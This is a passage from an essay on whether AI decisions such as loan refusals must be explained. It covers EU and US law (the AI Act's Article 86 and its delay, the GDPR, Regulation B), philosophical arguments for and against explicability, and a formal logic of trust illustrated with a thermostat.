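- The decision has legal effects for her or affects her about as seriously, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

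Annex III includes systems for education, employment, law enforcement, migration and justice. The relevant entry, which DLA Piper (2026) quotes, covers AI intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score.

The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. In the loan case, the deployer is the bank, not the firm that built the software. The applicant would learn what part the score played and the main grounds for the decision, which should include any the officer added. The article doesn't specify how much the bank must reveal about the reasons behind the score itself. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also gives her no right to contest the refusal.

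Article 86 has two further limits. It applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so AlgoSoc concludes that it matters only for people who can't get an explanation under the GDPR. It also covers only what the Act defines as AI systems, which must infer from their inputs how to produce an output. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) stress that some automated decision-making software falls outside this definition. A bank that uses simple hand-written rules to reject applicants might therefore owe them an explanation under the GDPR but not under the AI Act.

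### When the right takes effect

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, delays them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The Commission proposed a delay in late 2025, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The European Parliament and Council adopted the regulation on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July.

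The amendment doesn't change Article 86 or its starting date, so the right has formally existed since August 2026, but nobody can use it yet. The delay also covers Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk, and until Article 6 applies there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) explained that under the original proposal, Article 86 might already apply but would have no practical effect. This reasoning still holds because the final text postpones the same part of the Act.

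Some applicants may have to wait much longer than December 2027 for a right to an explanation. The Act will apply to systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start only if their design changes significantly after that date. According to the amendment's preamble, a system counts as already on the market if one unit of the same type and model was on the market before that date. A private bank could therefore buy an existing lending system in 2028 and apparently owe its applicants no explanation under Article 86, as long as nobody significantly redesigned it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

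### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The American rule is older and simpler. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a law against discrimination in lending, entitles people to the specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. This applies whether a person, a hand-written rule or a learned model made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons, and telling the applicant that her score was too low isn't enough.

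The reasons can still be very brief. The official commentary on Regulation B doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A lender could list only "length of credit history" without explaining why it cared about that, which is what Taylor's mortgage applicant needed to know.

The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), issued two circulars about how this duty applies to AI. In the first, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even if they rely on complex algorithms. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* explains that this included models so opaque that the lender couldn't identify the reasons. A lender with such a model would have had to find a way to identify them or stop using it. In the second, the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders could not pick reasons from the checklist on its sample forms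 if those reasons didn't accurately describe the decision.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. This removed the bureau's interpretation of the Act and Regulation B, but both remain in force, and neither exempts complex models. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) predicts that federal and state enforcement and private lawsuits will continue to shape companies' obligations, and notes that courts and other regulators may already have adopted positions from the withdrawn guidance. American applicants are still entitled to reasons, but lenders that give vague or inaccurate ones are less likely to face action from the federal regulator than they were in 2023.

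### What the refused applicant could claim

A person's rights in the EU depend on how a bank reached its decision about them, while in the United States their rights are the same however the bank decided.

| How the bank decided | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 (in practice from December 2027) | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learned system refused her and nobody reviewed the result | An explanation of how the bank used her data, and usually a human who can reconsider | Nothing more, since the GDPR already provides an explanation | The specific principal reasons |
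| An officer signed the refusal but almost always follows the score | Probably the same, after the SCHUFA judgment | Probably nothing more | The specific principal reasons |
| An officer weighed the score against other evidence | A copy of her data, but no guaranteed explanation | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The specific principal reasons |
| Simple hand-written rules refused her automatically | An explanation, and usually a human who can reconsider | Nothing, if the software isn't an AI system under the Act | The specific principal reasons |

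The bank considered the third applicant's case more carefully than the others, yet until December 2027 neither the GDPR nor the AI Act guarantees her an explanation. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit provides for an explanation whenever a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of her data, but it doesn't cover mortgages.

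## Should the requirement fall on the AI, fall on the decision, or be dropped?

Under American credit law, the duty to give reasons comes from the refusal itself, while under EU law it depends partly on the software. Philosophers also disagree about whether the duty should attach to the decision or to the AI. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that it belongs to particular decisions, not to AI. He adds that a principle of explicability for AI would keep people from using harmless systems. Where people do need an explanation, he thinks meeting the principle would make machine learning unnecessary.

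### Hitting and dancing

Robbins thinks people who demand explicable AI put the requirement in the wrong place. They notice that refusing a loan or lengthening a prison sentence calls for a reason, and then place the requirement on the machine rather than the decision. He illustrates the mistake with his daughter. When she hits her brother, he expects her to explain herself because she hurt someone. When she suddenly starts dancing and says she doesn't know why, he is content with that, since the dance hurt nobody. It would be absurd to conclude from the first case that children must have a justification ready for everything they do.

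If a father asks his daughter why she hit her brother, she could truthfully say that she raised her right arm and moved it forward at speed, but he wants to hear that her brother took her favourite stuffed animal. A bank also gives the wrong sort of answer if it says that a refused application resembled those of people who later defaulted, because that describes how its system treats everyone. Robbins wants the considerations that counted in the particular case, so that someone can accept, challenge or overrule the refusal.

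Many lists of AI principles cover only decisions that significantly affect people. Robbins replies that this concedes his point, because any specification of which decisions need explaining applies equally to human decisions, so the principle no longer has anything to do with AI.

Robbins is right about where the duty comes from, and Cheon's version, which covers only morally significant outputs, already allows for this. But whoever or whatever makes the decisions still has to meet the duty attached to them. A bank that installs a lending system knows the system will refuse thousands of people. If every refusal needs a reason, the bank needs a system, or a combination of system and staff, that can supply one, and it has to arrange this before the first application arrives. Likewise, a judge doesn't have to explain her personal choices, but no court should appoint a judge who can't write a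 judgment. Robbins reaches a similar conclusion when he says that the need to explain refused loans is a good reason not to leave lending decisions to an opaque system.

### Systems that nobody needs to explain

AlphaGo beat the Go champion Ke Jie without explaining any of its moves, and the lack of explanation harmed nobody. Robbins gives several more practical examples. Banks use machine learning to spot fraudulent card payments, and when the software flags one, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms the purchase. A false alarm is annoying, but the customer can overrule it. Another system analyses emergency calls for voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest. It recognised them 93% of the time, against 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins fears that requiring every AI system to be explicable would force designers to give up such tools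 or replace them with weaker software programmed by hand.

Robbins's favourite example is software that classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or harmless. Dermatologists do this by looking. They have rules of thumb about size, colour and shape, but find it hard to say exactly what a malignant mole looks like, and nobody requires them to. The software outperforms them, and a positive result leads only to a biopsy. Robbins sees no reason to demand more explanation from the software than from the doctor.

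These examples are a good argument against any principle that covers all AI, but they are less convincing as examples of low risk. A biopsy follows only if the software classifies the mole as cancerous. If it wrongly classifies a mole as harmless, the patient may go home with an untreated cancer, and no later step in the procedure catches the mistake. Robbins says the emergency-call system can't cause harm because a missed cardiac arrest is no worse than having no system, but he mentions in a footnote the worry that operators may stop listening for signs the software hasn't flagged.

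However, an explanation might not be the best protection against such errors. Robbins points out that the mole software does badly on dark skin. This happens even though the software doesn't count skin colour as a sign of cancer. Testing it separately on people with different skin colours would reveal the problem, but an explanation of one patient's result probably would not.

### The catch

Robbins names his third and most ambitious argument after Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*. Suppose a bank has spent millions on a lending system that is as accurate as the old one and explains its decisions. The system refuses an applicant because she is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin, and a loan officer overturns the refusal. It accepts another applicant because he has little debt compared with his savings and a high income compared with his rent, and the officer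 approves. In both cases the explanation is useful only because the officer already knows which considerations are acceptable. Robbins argues that if the bank knows this, it could write those considerations into an ordinary program and do without machine learning.

If nobody has a list of acceptable reasons for a decision, Robbins thinks an explanation can't justify it. Software that painted a modern picture might give a reason for each brushstroke, but people have no agreed standard for brushstrokes, so they couldn't use the reasons to accept or reject one. An unexpected reason can still teach people something. If a diagnostic system relied on a particular eye colour, researchers could test whether that colour is linked to the disease, but once they had confirmed the link, they could add it to a conventional program. He concludes that explicable machine learning is useful for acquiring knowledge,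 but that nobody has a moral duty to build it.

The argument assumes that checking a reason means looking it up on a complete list. But in Robbins's own example, the officer can see that height is irrelevant without being able to name everything that is relevant. Caruana and colleagues (2015) revisited a model that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals had sent patients with asthma to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent them home. Any doctor who saw that the model counted asthma as lowering the risk of death would know something was wrong, even though no doctor could list everything that determines who survives pneumonia.

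Other reasons are not on anyone's list, and people often work out what they think of a reason only when they encounter it. Suppose the lending system marks an applicant down for applying at three in the morning. The officer has probably never considered whether that should count, but can think about it now and might conclude that such a rule would hurt night-shift workers.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes another gap, between knowing which factors should count in a decision and knowing how to weigh them. A law school might agree that admissions should depend only on university grades and entrance test scores, without knowing which combination of the two picks out the most talented students. Machine learning can find that combination. Lenders have the same problem. They have long known that income, debts and repayment history matter, but not exactly how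 much debt a good repayment record should offset. Someone who writes the rule "refuse if debt payments exceed 40% of income" has to guess the 40%, and putting the rule in an ordinary program doesn't justify the guess.

This refutes the claim that a bank with a list of acceptable considerations has no use for machine learning, but it doesn't show that the bank needs an opaque system. If the bank wants only the weights for a few agreed factors, a readable model such as a linear regression can learn them from past loans. Opaque models are useful when the weights depend on each other in complicated ways, or when the inputs are images or text. Babic and colleagues themselves favour simple models for critical decisions where such models work, and think the main obstacle is the difficulty of scaling them up.

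Robbins's alternative isn't always explicable either, since a hand-written program that captured everything a good lender considers might have too many rules for anyone to understand.

### Checking the answer instead of the reasons

In a later paper, *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) asks which outputs people can check, setting aside the question of which decisions matter. If he asks his daughter whether she cleaned her room, he can go and look, but if she tells him that school was great, he can't verify it, so he might ask what made it great. An explanation is worth having in the second case because there is nothing to inspect.

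He sorts AI outputs on this basis. Some have an answer that someone can establish independently. A person can look at a photograph to see whether it contains a cat, and a biopsy will show whether a mole is cancerous. Moves in a game can be judged by their results. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol was one that a human had an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Commentators thought it was strange or bad until the rest of the game showed how good it was.

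Nobody can check in this way whether a hiring system has found the best candidate. Even if the person hired does well in the job, someone the company rejected might have done better. Members of a hiring committee also disagree about what "good" means, for example whether to count a researcher's citations or read a sample of the work. Robbins calls such outputs ideals. He puts generated text and pictures in a separate group, because people can check the factual claims in a text but can't verify the whole text as correct or incorrect.

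Robbins concludes that post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the output, are either unnecessary or unreliable as a way to keep control of that output. A doctor who can check a diagnosis with a biopsy already has all the control she needs. People do need an explanation when they can't check the output, but they can't rely on a post hoc one. Machine learning is meant to find patterns that people can't put into words, so nobody can judge whether an explanation in words matches the pattern the system used. Robbins compares using such an explanation to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members.

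This also strengthens his case against relying on an officer to spot bad reasons. A lending system's explanation probably won't list race as a factor. The system may have combined the applicant's address, name and other details into a proxy for race that no one reading the explanation would recognise.

Outputs don't divide neatly into checkable and uncheckable. The biopsy checks only the moles that the software flags. Loans are even harder to classify. Robbins discusses a loan refusal alongside hiring, yet whether a borrower repays is as plain a fact as whether a mole is cancerous. But a bank never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid, so it could have checked the refusal only by making the loan. The timing of the check also differs, since a biopsy result arrives before surgery, whereas a bank may wait years to discover that it misjudged someone.

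The comparison with translation is also too pessimistic. If an explanation attributes a refusal to low income, an analyst can raise the income on the form and see whether the answer changes. This doesn't reveal everything the system did, but it can expose some false explanations without anyone reading the system's internal patterns. Robbins's practical advice still holds despite these objections. He accepts that explanations are essential in certain contexts and recommends avoiding black-box models there. He therefore makes the requirement stricter rather than dropping it, because he doesn't accept a post hoc explanation as a way of meeting it.

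### Four principles or five?

Some critics accept explanations and object only to calling explicability a principle. Ursin, Timmermann and Steger (2022), writing about AI in radiology, argue that the four principles of bioethics already require whatever explicability would add. Doing good and avoiding harm require doctors to explain their reasoning so that others can catch dangerous mistakes. Autonomy requires informed consent, which patients can't give unless they understand how they were assessed. Justice requires that they can appeal. Cortese and colleagues (2022) add that a real principle states an end worth pursuing for itself, while explicability always serves something else. Floridi and Cowls seem to partly concede this, since they present explicability as a fifth principle that makes it possible to fulfil the other four.

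The objection assumes that principles belong at the most general level of morality. On an older understanding, the four principles of bioethics are mid-level. People who disagree about moral theory can still accept them, and they are specific enough to guide a doctor. A rule that supports other rules can be a principle in this sense. DeMarco (2005) proposed adding a "mutuality principle" to bioethics to help the other four work. It requires people to look for ways to promote all the basic moral values together so that they don't have to sacrifice one to another. Explicability could have a similar status, requiring developers and doctors to create the conditions in which anyone can tell whether a system is harmful or unfair.

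This defence justifies calling explicability a "principle", but it is less clear that rival moral theories agree on it. Someone who judges actions only by their consequences would use an opaque diagnostic tool if it saved more lives than a readable one. The dispute makes little difference to the refused applicant. Even if explanations matter only because they help to prevent harm, protect autonomy and secure fairness, she has an interest in all three, so the bank owes her an explanation whether or not explicability counts as a fifth principle.

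### Are people any easier to explain?

A loan officer's decision can also be hard to explain. Psychologists have found that the reasons people give for their actions often differ from what caused them, and experts rely heavily on hunches. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that much human decision-making has its own transparency problems, and London (2019) argues that opaque AI is not radically different from routine parts of medicine. Anyone who thinks decisions must be explicable therefore faces a dilemma. Applying the principle to everyone would rule out a great deal of ordinary medical practice that ethicists have never objected to, but applying it only to AI looks like a double standard.

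One response is to deny that people and machines are equally opaque. A doctor may be unable to say why she made a diagnosis, but others can often find out by looking at the textbooks and senior colleagues she learned from, her hospital's protocols and the habits of her profession. Peters (2022) argues that a judgement can be rational even when the mental process behind it is hidden, because experts absorb social norms as they train and those norms can supply the reasons. People also shape an AI system by choosing its inputs and labelling its training data, but the patterns it finds have no reliable connection to standards that people have examined and accepted. On this view, the reasons for a decision must be discoverable, but the decision-maker doesn't have to be the one who gives them.

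The answer works best for typical decisions. A bank's lending manual explains why its officers turn down people with large debts. It doesn't explain why one officer refused an applicant whom a colleague would have accepted, and such refusals are the most likely to be unfair. Studying the profession might reveal a prejudice that most officers share, but not one officer's private dislike.

Others, such as Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), defend the double standard. There is at least one good reason for it. An officer with an odd view of self-employed people affects only the applicants who reach that officer's desk, who can try another branch. If the bank's model has the same quirk, it affects every self-employed applicant at every branch.

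In the legal debate about decisions by public authorities, some argue that because brains are as inaccessible as AI systems, the law should require of AI only what it already requires of officials. Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023) objected that justifying an official decision means giving the considerations that moved the official, not describing brain chemistry. People can ask for those considerations, so humans are not black boxes in the respect that matters.

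Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, agree that the chemistry is irrelevant but think the official's motives are irrelevant too. An official acts for an institution, and someone who asks for reasons wants to know what justifies the institution's decision under the law. If software can write reasons as good as a competent official's, it doesn't matter that there is no motive behind them. Slosser and Olsen add that people readily invent flattering explanations of their own conduct, and that this is a major reason the law made decisions reviewable.

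### Asking for a justification instead

Babic and colleagues apply the same thought to AI in general. They would ask whether a system's output was right instead of why the system produced it. In Baum and colleagues' terms, they want the normative reasons that count in favour of a decision instead of the motivating reasons that led to it. Their example is John, who worries that he has a blood-borne disease. He gives blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. This explains his behaviour completely but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

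According to Babic and colleagues, the motivating reasons of a complex model can't be known. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that fit a simpler model to an output afterwards, are supposed to supply these reasons but don't. People can work out normative reasons by moral argument, without having to find them inside the model. Doing so after the event does no harm, because a justification isn't meant to describe what the system did.

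Babic and colleagues use several medical cases to show that explanations often miss the point:

- A hospital uses an opaque system to predict when patients will die. Whether to tell a patient is a hard question, because the news could disrupt what remains of her life. An account of how the system reached its estimate wouldn't help to answer it.
- Another system decides who receives scarce donor organs. What needs defending is the resulting pattern of who gets one.
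- Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain, and patients trust it because of the trials and institutions behind it.

They also describe an organ-allocation program that is simple, public and fair, except that it cuts by a tenth the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. People would understand this program perfectly and trust it less as a result.

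Babic and colleagues then imagine a queue of 100 people waiting for kidneys. Half are Black, in their twenties and healthy apart from needing a kidney, and half are white, in their fifties and in poor health. The system puts all the white patients first, which leaves Tom, who is Black, in 57th place. The people responsible would find it very hard to justify this ranking by how much each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many good years it would bring, or perhaps by a rule that race must never count. The ranking might be easier to justify if it had been drawn by lot, but Babic and colleagues doubt that a lottery is normally an acceptable way to share out organs.

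They define a justifiable system as one whose distribution of expected benefits and harms has an acceptable ethical defence, based on its results, its procedure or both. They wouldn't demand a justification for every output. High-speed trading needs none, a patient refused scarce treatment might claim one as a right, and people could apply for one in cases that fall in between. Requiring a stated justification gives critics something to challenge, makes the institution stop and think, and treats the person who lost out with respect.

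This would serve many of the purposes of explanations. Vredenburgh's applicants mostly need to know the rules and the main reasons for them, which a justification would include. It would also answer Taylor's question about why a lender should care how long someone has been borrowing.

### When the real reason matters

But a decision can have a good justification that had nothing to do with why anyone made it. Babic and colleagues compare their proposal to the work of an appeal judge, who examines the reasons a trial judge gave without asking whether that judge, a former prosecutor, secretly favours the police. In a footnote, they allow an exception for a judge who took a bribe. Discrimination calls for the same exception. If Herbert, the human resources manager, rejects April because she is Black, another candidate's better grades are no defence.

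Robbins gives the example of an algorithm that labels a man a dangerous criminal because of his race. The man happens to be dangerous, so the label is correct, but a judge should still reject a classification made on that basis. Babic and colleagues say their proposal carries out Robbins's idea that decisions, not deciders, need explaining. But they disagree with him about whether an explanation must give the considerations that actually contributed to the result. Robbins thinks it must, because the same bad consideration will produce a wrong result for somebody else. For the same reason, he would distrust a chess program that found an excellent move by making the board look balanced.

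Lending law supports Robbins here, since both the CJEU and American credit law require the reasons that actually led to a refusal, not reasons that could have supported it. Slosser and Olsen may be right about administrative decisions, where a court can often correct a bad decision by checking it against the law. But a bank has wide freedom to refuse people, so it can nearly always find a respectable reason, and asking for its actual reason may be the only way to detect a bad one.

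The paracetamol case also has limits. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, separates two views of when a doctor may use an opaque system. On the Validation View, the system only needs to have passed the kind of tests that drugs have to pass. On the Explanation View, the doctor also needs to understand why it produced a particular output. Holm accepts that testing alone may sometimes be enough, but not when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. In a case he takes from Bjerring and Busch, a system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. She will want to know why this is likely to work better than the alternatives, and being told that the system is usually right gives her nothing to weigh against what matters to her.

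A supporter of justification could reply that the doctor should draw the reasons from medical research, which will often work. But the system may recommend the operation because of a pattern that researchers haven't discovered, and then the doctor has no independent reasons to offer. Similarly, a bank can justify its policy of lending to people who are likely to repay, but it can't justify refusing a particular applicant if it can't explain, independently of the model, why she is unlikely to repay.

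### Could software write the justifications?

Babic and colleagues want people to write the justifications, because they don't think facts in a training set can settle which values should prevail. Under a bolder proposal, software would write the justifications too. One model makes a recommendation, and a second, trained on moral philosophy and the relevant science, generates an argument that the recommendation is correct. That argument need not match how the first model reached the recommendation.

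Suppose that a man with advanced cancer comes from a community in which meals are central to life. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years but would ruin his enjoyment of food, and he would see little point in living like that. His doctor has overlooked this and leans towards chemotherapy. The first model recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnicity, which correlates with his preferences and his risk of side effects. A true explanation would include the fact that his ethnicity counted, which sounds alarming and wouldn't help either of them see why palliative care suits him. A good justification would remind the doctor how much the man values food and that chemotherapy would ruin his enjoyment of it.

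The example is attractive because the recommendation is right. The proposal looks riskier at a bank that secretly requires a credit score of 720 from Black applicants and 660 from white ones. Either threshold is reasonable by itself, so an officer who reads one justification at a time will find every refusal sensible. Supporters answer that the bank should audit the justifications together, and that a single explanation could hide the same bias. They are right, but an audit will find the two thresholds only if the justifications state them consistently. A fluent model could cite the credit score in one letter and debt or length of employment in the next.

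Supporters also expect bad justifications to be detectable, since an argument for a false conclusion must contain a false premise or a faulty step. But to find the fault, the officer would need to be good at resisting a persuasive case for whatever the system had decided. Supporters admit that plausible but mistaken arguments could lead people to accept outputs they should reject.

### What the officer needs in order to disagree

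Buijsman argues that decision-makers need explanations even if only results matter, because a system's accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of the people who use it. He cites experiments in which people adjusted poorly to the quality of their software. Yin and colleagues (2019) told some participants that a model was 95% accurate and others that it was 60% accurate. The first group agreed with the model 81% of the time and the second 75%, a small difference given the gap in stated accuracy.

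Professionals have trouble too. In a 2023 experiment, 758 consultants from the firm BCG worked on business tasks, some of them with the language model GPT-4. On product ideas, which the model was good at, consultants who used it did 40% better than those without it. On a problem where the model missed information about the context, they did 23% worse. A short training session on using the model widened that gap to 29%, compared with 16% for consultants who used it untrained. Models have improved a lot since then, but people may just check a better model less, as Dell'Acqua found with recruiters.

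Some evidence suggests that giving reasons helps. Spatola (2024) gave people logic puzzles and a chatbot that supplied either bare answers or answers with explanations. People who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more and kept relying on it after it began to make mistakes. This fits other experiments, in which explanations helped mainly when they made the output easy to check.

The officer needs information that would be different if the system were wrong, so a justification that would fit any output equally well doesn't help. For example, the bank could say that it lends responsibly and treats everyone alike whether or not the system was right. A report that the system counted a debt the applicant has repaid would show the officer an error.

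An applicant's complaint can still reveal mistakes that the officer missed, but Buijsman thinks that opacity makes this harder too. The applicant may accept all the bank's facts and dispute only what it concluded from them, which she can't do without knowing the reasoning. Henin and Le Métayer (2021) designed a procedure in which people propose a different rule for cases like theirs and the system tries to show that its own rule is better. Buijsman replies that nobody knows exactly where an opaque system currently draws the line, so it is hard to say what the new rule would change.

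He concedes that if opaque AI produces better results despite all this, someone who cares only about results has no reason to object to it. He would let banks and hospitals use it, but would limit its role so that people can still explain the outcome themselves, rather than let it largely replace the decision.

Three existing designs show what he means. One, for sepsis, suggests possibilities for doctors to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty, rather than telling them whether the patient has the condition. The doctors then base their diagnosis on test results they understand. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined each scan separately, in place of the usual two radiologists, and a woman went for further tests if either flagged something suspicious. This saved a lot of work and detected more cancers. At a health insurer, software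 pays claims that it scores highly and sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without AI help, so a person can explain every rejection.

The insurer's arrangement follows Robbins's rule closely. It requires an explanation for rejections, the decisions that need one, and leaves the others to the opaque system. A bank could copy it by letting its model approve the safest applications and giving the rest to officers who never see the model's score. Applicants refused by an officer would then get that officer's actual reasons.

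This would make the bank's decisions less accurate if its model judges doubtful cases better than its officers do, since those are the cases it would hand over to them. Mistaken approvals can also do more harm in lending than in insurance. A claimant who is paid by mistake has nothing to complain about, but a borrower who gets a mortgage she can't afford may lose her home, and no one at the bank could tell her why it thought she could repay.

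## How does formal logic define trust in an agent that acts for someone?

A bank that lets an opaque model approve loans trusts the model with its money. Whether this trust requires anyone to understand the model's choices depends on what trust is. Logicians have tried to define trust exactly, using formulas that show what trusting someone does and does not imply. Many start from a theory by the Italian researchers Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone.

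### A goal and three beliefs

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, call trust the mental "counter-part of delegation". A person who delegates relies on someone else's action to get something she wants, and trust is the state of mind behind that reliance. Trust therefore involves a truster, a trustee, an action and a goal. A patient may trust her doctor to treat her flu but not to repair her car. The action can also be an omission, as when people trust a contact-tracing app not to reveal their location to the police.

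Logicians usually reduce the theory to four conditions:

- The truster has the goal.
- She believes that the trustee's action would achieve it.
- She believes that the trustee can perform the action.
- She believes that the trustee will perform it.

*Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, by Herzig, Lorini, Castelfranchi and colleagues, separates trust from mere foresight by requiring the truster to have a goal. Someone may foresee that a bank will refuse a stranger's application, but she isn't trusting the bank to do so if she has nothing at stake.

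Castelfranchi and Falcone's own list also requires the truster to believe that she needs the trustee, or is at least better off relying on it, and that her goal will be achieved. If the trustee has a mind, she must believe that it intends to act, won't change its mind and is confident of its ability. But the trustee doesn't need a mind, and *Principles of trust for MAS*, their earlier paper on multi-agent systems, starts with reliance on objects and tools.

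Castelfranchi and Falcone developed their theory of trust to counter economists such as Oliver Williamson, who thought the word "trust" added nothing to an estimate of risk. They imagine an anxious father, Mr Brown, whose daughter is out with a boy from her brother's school. He would ask his son about the boy's character and upbringing rather than the probability that the boy will assault her, because any estimate of that risk has to come from facts like these.

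The degree of trust can be calculated by multiplying the truster's levels of confidence in the trustee's opportunity, ability and willingness to act. Suppose a bank is sure that a contractor will have the opportunity to do a job, 90% sure that it has the skill and 60% sure that it will be willing to do it. The degree of trust is 1 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. If the figures for skill and willingness were swapped, the bank would need to arrange training instead of a penalty for delay, but the degree of trust would still be 54%.

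In their view, a truster needs a "theory of the mind" of the trustee, which seems to require an explanation of the trustee's behaviour. Mr Brown, for example, wants to know what sort of boy this is, and so why he would behave well. Yet they accept in a footnote that rational trust can rest on repeated experience, without any understanding of the process behind it. The verbal theory therefore leaves unclear whether trust requires explanation, whereas a formula must settle the question because it either includes that condition or doesn't.

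### Herzig's minimal logic

*A minimal logic of trust*, by the logician Andreas Herzig, expresses the four conditions as formulas, using as few logical tools as possible. It describes the world with variables that are true or false, such as h for "the heating is on". For each agent and variable, it adds one formula for control and one for attempted change, so c₂h means that agent 2 controls h, and t₂h means that agent 2 attempts to change it. "Attempts" is used broadly enough to include a device sending a signal to the boiler.

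A variable changes its value at the next moment if some agent both controls it and attempts to change it. Otherwise, it keeps its value. Control never changes, and agents stop attempting a change once they have achieved it. In Herzig's example, agent 1 attempts to change both the heating and the window but controls only the heating. At the next moment, the heating is on, the window is as it was, and agent 1 is still attempting to change the window.

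The usual signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if … then) combine these items. Herzig adds three operators:

- Xφ means that φ will be true at the next moment.
- □φ means that φ is true whatever the agents attempt. To test it, one keeps the facts and everyone's control fixed and runs through every possible combination of attempts.
- B₁φ means that agent 1 believes φ, so that φ holds in every situation agent 1 considers possible. Beliefs can be false, but they are always consistent.

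An action consists of the variables it changes and those it leaves unchanged. Herzig can use these pieces to define everything in the four conditions. The last column of the table applies the definitions to a tenant (agent 1) who trusts her thermostat (agent 2) to turn on the heating.

| Term | Herzig's definition | The thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Can | The trustee controls every variable in the action | c₂h |
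| Will | The trustee attempts to change the variables the action changes, and no others in the action | t₂h |
| Causes | □((Can ∧ Will) → goal) | □((c₂h ∧ t₂h) → Xh) |
| Goal | The truster believes that the goal is reached in every future she prefers | B₁□(Xh → Xh) |
| Trust | Goal ∧ B₁Causes ∧ B₁Can ∧ B₁Will | All of the above, with the last three as beliefs of the tenant |

### The thermostat, step by step

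The heating is off, and the tenant knows it. She prefers the futures in which it is on at the next moment. Xh (the heating is on at the next moment) is true in all of these futures, so she has the goal Xh.

She also believes that the thermostat's action would achieve this goal. Since h is now false, changing it makes it true. No other agent can undo this, because in this logic a variable changes only once however many agents try to change it. The formula □((c₂h ∧ t₂h) → Xh) is therefore true whenever the heating is off, and the tenant, who believes it is off, believes the formula too. If she thought the heating was already on, she would expect the same action to turn it off, and so couldn't trust the thermostat in this way. Herzig, Lorini and Moisan had used a different kind of action in *A simple logic of trust based on propositional assignments*, which sets a variable to true or to false.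 Such an action has the same result whether the heating is on or off beforehand.

Finally, the tenant believes that the thermostat controls the heating (B₁c₂h) and that it is trying to change the heating (B₁t₂h). All four conditions now hold, so she trusts the thermostat.

A prediction follows in three steps:

1. She believes that, whatever anyone attempts, the heating will come on if the thermostat controls it and attempts to change it. Whatever holds for all possible attempts holds for the actual ones, so B₁((c₂h ∧ t₂h) → Xh).
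2. She believes that the thermostat controls the heating and that it is attempting to change it, so B₁(c₂h ∧ t₂h).
3. People in this logic believe what follows from their beliefs, so B₁Xh. She believes that the heating will come on.

The same steps work for any truster, trustee, action and goal. Anyone who trusts an agent in Herzig's sense predicts that the agent will perform the action and achieve the goal. Castelfranchi and Falcone listed the belief in success as a separate ingredient of trust, but in Herzig's definition it follows from the other ingredients.

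The tenant can trust the thermostat even if the prediction is wrong. If the boiler broke down an hour ago, for example, the thermostat no longer controls the heating and the flat stays cold. Conversely, Herzig points out that experts judged many contact-tracing apps trustworthy during the COVID-19 pandemic, but many citizens still didn't trust them. The formula covers both warranted and unwarranted trust because its language can't express whether the trustee's trustworthiness caused the truster's beliefs.

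A person can also predict the result without trusting the agent. If the tenant thinks her landlord will turn on the heating from his phone while the thermostat does nothing, she has the same goal and expects the same result, but she is relying on her landlord.

Trusting an agent to preserve something depends much more on who else has control than trusting it to bring something about. To trust the thermostat to keep the heating on, the tenant must believe that it controls the heating and won't try to change it, and that this guarantees the heating will stay on whatever anyone else tries. There is no such guarantee if the landlord can also control the heating from his phone, since he could switch it off.

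### Why did it switch on?

If a visitor asks the tenant why the heating came on, she can answer that the thermostat was able to turn it on and attempted to. She may not know why it attempted to, and the definition doesn't require her to know.

Adding a condition about the thermostat's reasons wouldn't be easy, because t₂h has no internal structure. One thermostat might attempt to turn on the heating because the room is at 16°C, and a faulty one might do so at random. If both are attempting it now, and the tenant's beliefs about them are otherwise the same, every formula true of the first is also true of the second. One could add a variable for "the room is cold", or even a belief that the thermostat acts whenever the room is cold, but no formula could state that it acts because of the cold.

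Likewise, a bank officer who wants to avoid bad loans, and believes that the bank's lending system can and will reject people who wouldn't repay, trusts the system in Herzig's sense without knowing any of what Baum and colleagues call its motivating reasons. Trust in an opaque system is therefore coherent, though it may be foolish.

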